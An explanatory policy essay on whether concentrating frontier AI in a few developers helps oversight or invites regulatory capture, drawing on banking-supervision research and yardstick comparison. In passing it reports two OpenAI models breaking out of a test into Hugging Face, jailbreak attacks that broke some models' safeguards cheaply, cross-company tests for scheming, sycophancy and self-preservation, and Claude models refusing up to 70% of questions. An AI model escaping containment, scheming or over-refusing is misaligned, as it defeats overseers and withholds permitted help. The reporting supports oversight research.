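# Whether Fewer Frontier AI Developers Are Easier to Oversee or Easier to Capture

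## The question and the terms it uses

A few companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and governments are still working out how to oversee those companies. A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Concentration means that a few such developers hold most of that capability. Some AI policy researchers think concentration helps oversight, because a regulator with six companies to watch can get to know each one well. Others think it does harm, because a few very large companies can sway their regulator, come to share interests with the state, or become too important to punish.

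In late 2026 the United States has roughly six frontier developers, and a few Chinese companies are some months behind. Five of the six (Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) had testing agreements with the US government by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The sixth is Meta, whose chief executive joined the White House meeting that led to a voluntary safety accord in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

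### Who oversees the developers now

An overseer is anyone outside a developer with the job of checking it. Most of the present ones can demand very little.

- CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI (formerly CAISI), can demand nothing: its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements and no power to compel.
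- The UK AI Security Institute can demand nothing either, and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain.
- The EU AI Office can demand documents, access to models (source code included) and changes to them, and can fine a developer, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
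- US states can demand what their own laws provide; California's SB 53 makes developers disclose certain safety information, notes Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*.
- Courts can demand documents and testimony, and can order damages or a change of conduct, but only once somebody sues.
- Private evaluators can demand what their contracts allow, and the companies pick them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026).

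The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is an exception among the specialist bodies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has been able to use that authority since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts that at more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. A company can also be fined for refusing to answer a question or blocking an evaluation, wherever its headquarters are. Before August the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate, and Anthropic let it see the Mythos model only in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

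Britain and the United States may yet move in the same direction. In October the British government tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed access to models and the power to stop a developer among the gaps in British law. In July, members of the US Congress proposed one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require developers to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). But the framework the White House finalised in August for testing models'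 hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

### Three steps of oversight

Oversight means finding out what a developer does, judging it against a standard, and being able to make the developer change it. This requires an overseer to detect a problem, be willing to act on it, and impose a consequence. An overseer that fails at one of these steps cannot make up for it by doing well at another.

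Detection can fail because nobody informs the overseer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office's new powers were then still days or weeks away, and although they allow it to request information, somebody still has to know what to ask about.

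Willingness is harder to observe from outside. Three months before the powers began, Christoph thought the open question was whether the AI Office would use them, and looked for a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. It has started about as quickly with AI. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Sending questions is easier than imposing fines, however. When the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, and any official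 now considering a fine on an American AI company has to take that threat into account.

Imposing a consequence on a developer requires legal power. If CAISSI's staff found a dangerous capability in a model, they could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but none of the centre's listed functions would let them stop the release. The AI Office could order the model off the European market. It also has a softer option, in which the developer offers commitments, the Commission makes them binding, and the case closes without a fine. Christoph compares this to the way the Commission settles competition cases.

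The number of developers need not affect all three steps in the same way. Having few developers could make problems easier to detect but also make officials more reluctant to act on them. In that case, each side of the argument would be right about the step it was considering, and the interesting question would be which step fails first.

### Capture, and how it differs from lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. People often use the phrase for any successful lobbying, which makes it nearly useless. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, applies a stricter test, under which a policy outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes harmful rules that officials devise without help from industry, as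 well as good rules that a company lobbied for.

OpenAI, for instance, asked policymakers this year to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Although CAISI tests OpenAI's models, this is lobbying and not capture unless the support came with conditions that made the testing worse. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and more money would probably help it do its job.

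The same centre also presents harder cases. Its page describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also has to test the companies it defends. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be toned down to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre attention and perhaps funds. The job description and the reporting line are reasons to watch for capture, but neither amounts to capture on the stricter test, because nobody has yet shown a harmful decision and traced it to the companies.

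The test is hard to apply because someone has to define the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals across 17 interviews. A licence that keeps small companies out of frontier AI will look like capture to someone who cares most about innovation, and like prudence to someone who fears a catastrophe. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies want strict rules because such rules keep rivals out. Most of the experts feared the opposite, that rules would be too weak to matter or that there would be none.

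Most of the interviewees also thought that American AI policy did not yet amount to capture. But there were only 17 interviews, and they took place in January and February 2024, a long time ago for this industry. The finding is useful mainly as a warning against equating influence with capture.

Two forms of capture do not require bribery or bad faith. Information capture arises because the overseer depends on the regulated company for information. (Wei and colleagues use the term more widely, for any way in which industry shapes what policymakers hear, including overwhelming them with documents.) An agency that sees only the tests a developer chooses to share may reason honestly and still reach the developer's conclusions. Cultural capture happens when overseers adopt the industry's outlook through shared backgrounds, friendships or admiration. An official who trained alongside a company's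 engineers may come to see a risk as they do. Wei and colleagues admit that this form is less clear-cut than the others, and it is also harder to prove.

### The case for few developers and the case for many

People who want to merge Western AI development into one project favor a small number of developers, as do some AI safety writers who would rather have one careful company well ahead than several in close competition. Frazier mentions that the Biden administration allegedly considered keeping the number of frontier firms fairly low. Supporters argue that an overseer with fewer developers to visit can spend longer on each, and that a developer with no close rival can more easily delay a release when an evaluator finds a problem. They also argue that thieves would have fewer places from which to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

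The case for fewer developers is most persuasive when the harm is irreversible, because one careless developer is enough to cause it. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster every year, six developers together have a chance of 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, while two have about 4%. These figures are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It does assume that the risk per developer stays the same as the number of developers falls. If the remaining two became so powerful that overseers left them alone, and each developer's risk rose to 6% as a result, the total would be about 12%, and the public would be no safer than with six.

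Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in an essay for the Civitas Institute that a smaller market is easier to capture. He also argues that a government regulating a concentrated industry has to be cautious because it could drive its few suppliers out of business. His main example is Western Union, which bought up the other American telegraph companies in the nineteenth century. A critic complained in 1883 that sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. Regulators occasionally tried to restore competition but mostly failed, and some of their efforts strengthened the company's position.

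Frazier also worries that regulators can create concentration. Frazier argues that costly approval rules for new drugs protect the big pharmaceutical companies from newcomers, and that heavy rules for AI could do the same. The proposed remedy is more competition, with public data, shared research and publicly funded computing power to help new developers enter the market. Frazier expects customers to choose the safer models if they have a range of options and decent information about them. Frazier concedes that having many frontier developers may make loss of control or stolen weights more likely, but accepts that risk on the grounds that concentration brings stagnation and capture as "a guarantee".

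That last claim is much too strong for the evidence. The telegraph prices show that customers got a bad deal, but not whether a regulator could have spotted and stopped dangerous conduct. The failed interventions are more relevant, but they come from one industry. Relying on customers is also a problem because they have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their own secrets, but much less reason to pay extra for one that will not break into a stranger's computers. The point that officials go easy on a company they cannot replace survives these objections, but it deserves better evidence than the telegraph provides.

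Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) falls between these positions. This research note considers whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought finds the overall answer "very unclear" and argues that readers shouldn't feel sure that centralising would be good. Its tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. A single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation might achieve much of that anyway. The project might be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more determined thieves. China might speed up in response. Forethought weighs these uncertain gains against one large drawback, the concentration of power, which would be worse if the project were closely tied to the government.

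Part of that downside is weaker oversight. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the technical skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. They would be less likely to notice, for example, if someone inside had trained the AI to secretly serve a particular person. Safeguards could replace some of this scrutiny, but Forethought doubts they would last, because a government can drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought says its conclusion might reverse if regulation turned out to be unable to slow a race among companies, or if only a single project could be made secure. It also suggests that how well either arrangement is run makes more difference than whether there is one project or several.

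### Which fall in the number?

Much of this disagreement is between people who have different numbers of developers in mind. If the number falls from many to six, an overseer has far fewer companies to monitor, and the remaining rivals can still watch one another. A fall from six to two reduces the overseer's work comparatively little, while leaving only one other company to compare each developer with and making far more of the country's AI depend on each. A fall from two to one removes the last rival.

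Forethought's note deals only with a fall from several projects to one, so a person could accept all of it and still prefer six developers to sixty. Frazier's examples also involve very few companies, with a near-monopoly in telegraphs and three big American carmakers. Neither source is much help to a government that has six developers and is deciding whether to welcome a seventh.

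## How the work of supervision changes with the number of developers

If an overseer of six frontier developers took on a seventh, its work would probably grow by less than a sixth. Some of the work has to be done separately for each company, such as learning who makes decisions there, how it guards its model weights and which of its internal tests to trust. The rest depends on what the industry as a whole does with its models, and would be needed whoever owned them. The larger the share of company-specific work, the more an overseer's workload shrinks when the number of developers falls.

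### Why a short list of companies should be cheaper to oversee

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, argues in some detail that fewer developers mean less supervisory work. Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that the product is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs this way. For AI, the proposed regulator would authorise each large training run before it began, agree on a list of safety requirements with the developer during training, check experiments against the list afterwards, and monitor the model once it was in use.

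Reviewing each model takes a lot of work, so the scheme depends on having few applicants. *Certified Safe* argues that with few companies, inspectors have fewer sites and developers to track, and fewer reviews run at the same time, so the regulator needs fewer experts and each developer gets a decision sooner. The paper treats the possibility of too many applicants as a minor concern because training a frontier model costs so much. It cites forecasts of $1 billion for a single model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032.

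Halving the number of developers reduces overlapping reviews much less if the remaining developers each release more models. Suppose a regulator can handle two reviews at once, and each of six developers has a model under review a quarter of the time. If the timing is random, three or more reviews will overlap about 17% of the time. With three developers, the figure falls below 2%. But if those three each release twice as many models, so that each has one under review half the time, the figure rises to 12.5%, erasing most of the reduction.

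The number of developers also affects what kind of regulation is practical for a government. It can write specific rules, such as requiring developers to run a particular set of tests before releasing a model, or it can state a broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Rules take effort to write and keep current, but officials can check compliance fairly mechanically. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that principles are quicker to write but usually take more work to enforce, because officials have to judge each company's approach on its merits.

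A regulator can make that judgement by asking for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer explains why its tests and safeguards make the risk acceptable, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Each system needs a fresh review, which makes this approach expensive. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, therefore list having few developers to regulate among the conditions that favour safety cases over rules. With few developers, they expect enforcement to cost the regulator less and reviews to be quicker and more thorough. They thought the number was small enough in 2024 but were unsure that it would stay so.

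The number of developers can determine whether rules or safety cases require fewer staff. In a hypothetical example, a regulator needs 60 staff to write and update a rulebook and another 5 per developer to check compliance, while reviewing safety cases takes 15 staff per developer and needs no rulebook. Both approaches need 90 staff when there are six developers. With three developers, safety cases need 45 staff and rules need 75, but with sixty developers, safety cases need 900 and rules need 360.

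Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and close oversight, perhaps with some officials working permanently in the developers' offices, as examiners do at large banks. They would add more rules as good practice became clearer. They want this regime only for frontier developers, partly because those few companies are rich enough to handle some legal uncertainty.

When there are few developers, a regulator can review each one's safety case in detail, but the quality of the review depends heavily on officials' judgement. Buhl and colleagues warn that subjective reviews may leave more room for undue favours, and that a regulator which never has to work out good safety practice for itself may develop less expertise. But they also think lobbyists may find rule-making easier to influence than safety case reviews, so they do not say which approach is more prone to capture. They acknowledge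 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries believe they do.

### Covering companies instead of models

The law partly determines how many companies a regulator has to oversee. Many proposals cover any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, often 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold covers more companies every year because computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient. In 2024, matching the capabilities of a model at that threshold cost more than $150 million. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would then have reason to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it to cover small but dangerous models.

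Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A high spending threshold would leave start-ups alone and concentrate the government's limited expertise on the companies that need it most. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small group.

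The approach also lets an overseer examine problems that aren't specific to one model, such as poor staff vetting or a failure to protect a valuable training method from spies. The overseer doesn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because the developer would report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or using.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss how this changes the overseer's workload. When a law attaches duties to companies, more of the overseer's work depends on the number of companies, so each one that drops off the list saves more effort. But the law can also keep the list short by setting a spending threshold. If only six of an industry's forty AI companies exceeded it, the overseer would get most of the benefit of a short list without any mergers.

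Spending is a poor guide to danger, though, if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate on its own, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They would still want special oversight of the largest developers, because their newest systems may create new risks. But if dangerous capabilities did spread, having fewer frontier developers would do little to help an overseer whose main problem was other developers.

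### A simple model of the workload

The division between company work and industry work fits into a short formula:

staff needed = N × F + W

N is the number of developers, F is the fixed number of oversight staff each one requires, and W is the number needed for work that grows with the industry's total activity, such as testing models and investigating incidents. In a purely illustrative case, F is 10, W is 60, and the overseer has 60 staff.

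| Developers | Staff needed | Share of the work that 60 staff can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 660 | 9% |
| 7 | 130 | 46% |
| 6 | 120 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 67% |
| 1 | 70 | 86% |
| 1, with W raised by half | 100 | 60% |

Coverage increases more than fivefold when the number of developers falls from sixty to six, but less than doubles when it falls from six to one. Adding a seventh developer lowers coverage by four percentage points, which a government could make up by hiring five people.

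The last row covers the case where one huge developer is harder to understand than several smaller ones doing the same total work. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how this could happen. A company might have one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about pathogens, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass its own tests even though the two together were dangerous. A company might also use one flawed model to train other models and to monitor its own security, so that a single fault would spread. The more systems a company runs together, the more connections an overseer has to trace. If that raises W from 60 to 90, coverage with a single developer drops from 86% to 60%, and most of the gain from having only one disappears.

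In the formula, each developer lost saves F staff, but the saving disappears if added complexity raises W by the same amount. Going from six developers to one saves 50 staff, and W would have to rise by 83% to cancel that. Going from six to three saves only 30, so a 50% rise is enough. Mergers that made the remaining developers moderately more complex could therefore leave the overseer needing as many staff for three developers as for six.

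W could also fall, because six companies test and release six competing families of models, and a merged company might drop some of them. The formula also treats F as constant, although regulators get faster with practice. According to *Certified Safe*, the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as the number of approved drugs rose significantly. An AI regulator with one or two companies to review would have fewer cases to learn from.

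### How supervisors' hours grow with the size of a bank

No published estimate of F or W exists for AI, but economists have studied the same question in American banking. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) uses records of the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors spent on individual banks. Larger banks took more hours, but hours rose more slowly than size. The New York Fed's slides on the research give an elasticity of 0.62, meaning that a bank with 1% more assets receives about 0.62% more hours. At that elasticity, a bank twice as large receives about 54% more hours. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), gives the increase as 62%, apparently by reading the elasticity as the effect of a doubling.

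If a fixed amount of banking is divided equally among N banks, an elasticity of 0.62 makes total supervisory hours proportional to N raised to the power 0.38. Merging six equal banks into three would cut the hours by 23%, and merging them into one would cut them by 49%. The savings in the illustrative model were 25% and 42%, so its invented numbers are at least roughly the right size. The comparison is only a rough guide, because banks have standard accounts that supervisors have long experience of reading, while the overseers of AI developers still disagree about what to measure.

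The hours measure how much attention supervisors gave, which may differ from how much the banks needed. Overstretched supervisors might neglect the largest banks. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) tried to distinguish neglect from efficiency with a model that estimates supervisors' priorities, resources and efficiency. They still found large economies of scale, and they found that supervisors gave disproportionate weight to large banks, which makes neglect a less likely explanation.

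Trouble at a bank can easily outweigh these savings. Supervisors grade banks from 1, the best, to 5. According to the New York Fed slides, with other things equal, a bank rated 3 receives about 93% more supervisory hours than one rated 1, and a bank rated 5 receives more than three and a half times as many. If two equal banks rated 1 merged and kept that rating, supervisors could expect to spend 23% less time on the merged bank than on the original pair. If its rating fell to 3, they could expect to spend about 49% more time than on the pair. An overseer deciding whether to welcome a merger should therefore give more weight to the merged company's likely conduct than to the number of companies left.

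There is also decent evidence that extra supervisory attention does some good. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each supervisory district with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. A bank's rank depends partly on the size of the other banks in its district, so similar banks can receive different amounts of attention. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, and the benefit was greater in downturns.

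This is probably the best support in the banking research for the idea that an overseer with few companies to visit can make each one safer. But the outcomes are very different from a stolen model or a loss of control, and steady earnings are easier to observe than good security.

Giving more attention to some companies can also mean giving less to others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted supervisors towards the largest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this increased average risk across all banks, although it was consistent with the aim of protecting the financial system as a whole. Their 2016 paper also found that supervisors moved hours between banks in times of stress, which suggests that their time was scarce. If something went wrong at one AI developer, an overseer with 60 staff would have to take investigators from the teams watching the others,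 perhaps just as those developers were hurrying to catch up.

### Whether concentrated banking systems have fewer crises

The closest thing to a direct test of the whole argument is *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007), a study of 69 countries between 1980 and 1997 that included 47 systemic banking crises. A crisis counted as systemic if, for example, the government froze deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent at least 2% of GDP on a rescue. The study measured concentration by the share of bank assets that the three largest banks held. This share averaged 72% and ranged from 19% in the United States to 100% in several African countries.

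Concentrated systems had fewer crises. An increase in concentration of one standard deviation, about 21 percentage points, was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the yearly probability of a crisis. That is a substantial difference, since the average probability was only 4%. The result held under several definitions of a crisis. It also held when the economists used concentration at the start of the period, which makes it less likely that the crises had caused the differences in concentration. They found no evidence that crises in concentrated systems were more expensive.

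One explanation the economists tested was that concentration helps because a few banks are easier to monitor. If so, its apparent effect should shrink once the analysis includes a good measure of how easy monitoring is. They tried the number of banks, legal limits on what banks could do besides lending (since simpler banks should be easier to follow), and the size of the main owner's financial stake. Adding the number of banks weakened the statistical result, but the result recovered when they also included the limits on banks' activities. They concluded that they had found no support for the monitoring explanation.

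That is weaker than evidence against it. Beck and colleagues rightly call their own measures "highly imperfect". A count of banks doesn't measure how many supervisors a country had or how skilled they were. Most of the data on regulation came from a 1999 survey, after the period they were studying. A concentrated banking system may also have many banks to supervise, since a country with three enormous banks can have dozens of small ones too.

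Diversification was the better-supported explanation. The link between concentration and crises disappeared when the economists controlled for the size of a country's economy, and weakened when they controlled for the average size of its banks. They suggest that concentrated systems tend to have bigger banks with a wider spread of loans, so trouble in one industry does less damage. The economy's size is a crude measure of diversification, and the result might reflect some other difference between large and small countries. If the economists are right, the finding is of little use for AI policy. A wide range of products does not protect an AI developer from theft the way a wide range of loans protects a bank from a slump in the property market, and it may give thieves more ways in.

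Other results in the study give less support to limiting the number of companies through regulation. Countries that rejected a larger share of applications to open banks had more crises, even after controlling for concentration. This suggests that a market with a few successful companies may differ from one in which officials keep newcomers out, although data on rejections were available for only part of the sample. Stronger legal powers for supervisors were not linked to fewer crises. Such powers may still be useful, especially given the timing of the data, but the result is a reason to doubt that a favourable market and strong legal powers are enough.

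Economists disagree about whether concentration makes banking more stable. Beck and colleagues found that systemic crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking, but they cite a 2003 study by De Nicoló and others that found a country's five largest banks were more fragile where banking was more concentrated. Both findings could be true, since one concerns the largest banks and the other concerns the collapse of a whole system. For frontier AI, the fragility of the largest companies may be the more relevant measure, because a disaster at one of them would do serious harm even if the rest of the industry carried on.

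### Budgets and staff

Funding matters more to the current oversight bodies than the number of developers does. Divided among the six or so American developers, CAISI's yearly budget comes to less than $2 million each, and the British institute's to about $13 million each. Even if mergers left only one developer, CAISI's whole budget would be less than the British figure for each of the six. Both bodies also do other work, so these figures are not what they actually spend on overseeing each developer. The EU AI Office has less to gain from mergers at the frontier because it also enforces rules on general-purpose models from companies behind the frontier.

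Aviation shows that an industry with few large manufacturers can still need a large regulator. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, but *Certified Safe* reports that the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The service is partly that large because it also certifies helicopters, engines and propellers, but much of its work clearly depends on how complicated the products are and how little the public tolerates accidents, which means that W in the model is large.

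A government that wants better coverage can therefore hire people. In the illustrative model, a fall from six developers to three reduces the staff needed by 30. If each costs $300,000 a year with overheads, that saves $9 million a year. This is almost as much as CAISI's $10 million budget, but tiny beside the $1 billion a year that a single company must spend to fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. It would be a poor reason to give up three competing developers. The companies could also pay for their own supervision, as drug companies partly do. In 2024, industry fees covered $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products. *Certified Safe* warns, however, that such fees can carry a risk of capture.

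A larger budget may not be enough to supervise more developers, because the experts may not be available at any salary a government would pay. According to figures from 2020 and earlier collected in *Certified Safe*, about 15% of Americans work in government, but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI do. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise think that technical competence would be scarce even with unlimited funding. If a country has only 60 people able and willing to do this job, having fewer developers would let it assign more of them to each one, which a larger budget could not do.

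*Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator with few experts could borrow academics for particular projects, or ask trusted developers to run automated tests themselves and keep its own specialists for the final decisions. Letting developers run the tests would probably save the most time but would also increase the risk of information capture.

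## What overseers learn by comparing developers

An overseer that lets a developer run its own tests has trouble judging the developer's excuses. Suppose the overseer asks a company to make its model resist people who want help with a cyberattack, and the company replies that nobody knows how to do this without ruining the product. That may be true, or the company may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. If there is only one frontier developer, nearly everyone who knows enough to tell the difference works there.

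A second developer can show that a safeguard is feasible by building it. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already use in their products. xAI and Google can still argue that these defences cost too much or annoy customers, but they can't call them impossible. If xAI had been the only developer, the same attack would have shown that Grok was easy to break, but not whether anyone could do better.

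One rival that has made a safeguard work is enough to prove it feasible, and an overseer is more likely to find such a rival when there are more developers. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of having made a given safeguard work, and one of six developers says it is infeasible, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the other five can contradict that claim. With two developers the chance is 30%, and with one it is zero. The 30% is invented, but the pattern would be similar for other values.

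### Shleifer's yardstick

Economists faced the same problem in industries such as water and electricity. A regulator that bases a monopoly's price on the monopoly's own costs gives it little reason to reduce them, and can't easily tell which costs were necessary. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company then keeps what it saves by cutting costs and can't charge customers for its own waste. Shleifer showed that under this rule each company chooses the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals in a similar way, with rates that depend on the patient's diagnosis.

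Yardstick comparison means judging a company by how similar companies perform. In its simplest form, the overseer compares each company with the average of the others, so a company's own result can't shift its benchmark.

For AI, the result might be the percentage of attacks that a model resists. Suppose each company's result is a common level, which reflects what present methods can achieve, plus an error of its own. If the errors are independent and each has variance s², then with N companies

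error variance of the benchmark = s²/(N − 1)

An overseer can compare each company's result with a benchmark, the average of the other companies' results. If the errors in those results are independent and each has variance s², the benchmark's error has variance s²/5 when there are six companies. With two companies the variance is s², because the benchmark is a single result. With one company there is no benchmark.

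If the typical error s is 5 percentage points, the benchmark is typically off by about 2.2 points with six developers and by 5 points with two. A score 10 points below its developer's benchmark is therefore more suspicious in a group of six than in a group of two. With two, the overseer also can't tell whether the lower scorer is careless or the higher scorer is unusually good. A third developer would help settle that.

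An overseer loses little of this precision when the number of developers falls from sixty to six. With N developers, the gap between a company and its benchmark has variance s²N/(N − 1), because both contain errors. The variance is 1.02s² with sixty developers, 1.2s² with six and 2s² with two.

Shleifer's rule also works when companies differ in ways the regulator can observe, as long as the rule adjusts for those differences. For example, an AI overseer would have to account for whether a company lets people download its model weights, because users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. Differences the overseer can't observe are more of a problem, because a company with a poor score can always blame them.

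### When developers make the same mistakes

The errors of AI developers are unlikely to be independent. Researchers move between the companies and read the same papers, and the companies buy from the same suppliers. If any two companies' errors have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

error variance of the benchmark = s²(1 + (N − 2)r)/(N − 1)

| Developers | Error variance if r = 0 | Error variance if r = 0.5 |
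|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02s² | 0.51s² |
| 6 | 0.20s² | 0.60s² |
| 3 | 0.50s² | 0.75s² |
| 2 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 1 | no benchmark | no benchmark |

At a correlation of 0.5, five rivals give the overseer less information about the common level than two independent ones would. Adding more developers hardly helps, because the variance never falls below 0.5s². A seventh company that hired its staff from the first six and used the same methods would add little information.

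Correlated errors do make companies easier to rank. Errors that two companies share cancel out when the overseer subtracts one result from the other, so the variance of the gap between a company and its benchmark falls to s²N(1 − r)/(N − 1). With six companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.6s², half the variance with independent errors. An overseer of very similar companies could rank them quite accurately while being badly wrong about how safe any of them was.

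### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. In one test, users tried to trick a model into revealing a password, and both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In one jailbreak scenario, though, they matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

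The most informative results concerned invented facts. On questions designed to provoke them, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more. The Claude results showed that a developer could avoid many of these errors, though frequent refusals made its models much less useful. An overseer that had seen only OpenAI's models might have concluded that no developer could yet avoid them. Refusing so often still wasn't a full solution, because the answers Claude did give were frequently wrong.

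Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model except o3. Engadget also reports that o3 and o4-mini were in line with Anthropic's own models, but Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists o4-mini among the models more willing to cooperate with misuse.

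OpenAI warned that its comparisons between its own models and Claude were not exact. In one set of tests, it gave Claude prompts that people had already found to work against particular OpenAI models, which probably made Claude look better than it was. An overseer can't remove that kind of bias by averaging over more tests of the same sort. How each company compared also depended on which of its models were tested. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on did worse.

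### Public rankings

Several outside groups now publish comparisons, so overseers don't have to wait for companies to test each other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains reports on 78 models. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An official who saw only the Google figure could not tell whether it was good.

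The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. They graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

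The result of applying the yardstick rule to these scores depends heavily on which companies are chosen as peers. The table shows each American-owned company's score beside the average scores of the other eight companies and of the other four American-owned ones.

| Company | Grade | Score | Average of the other eight | Average of the other four American-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
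| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.07 |

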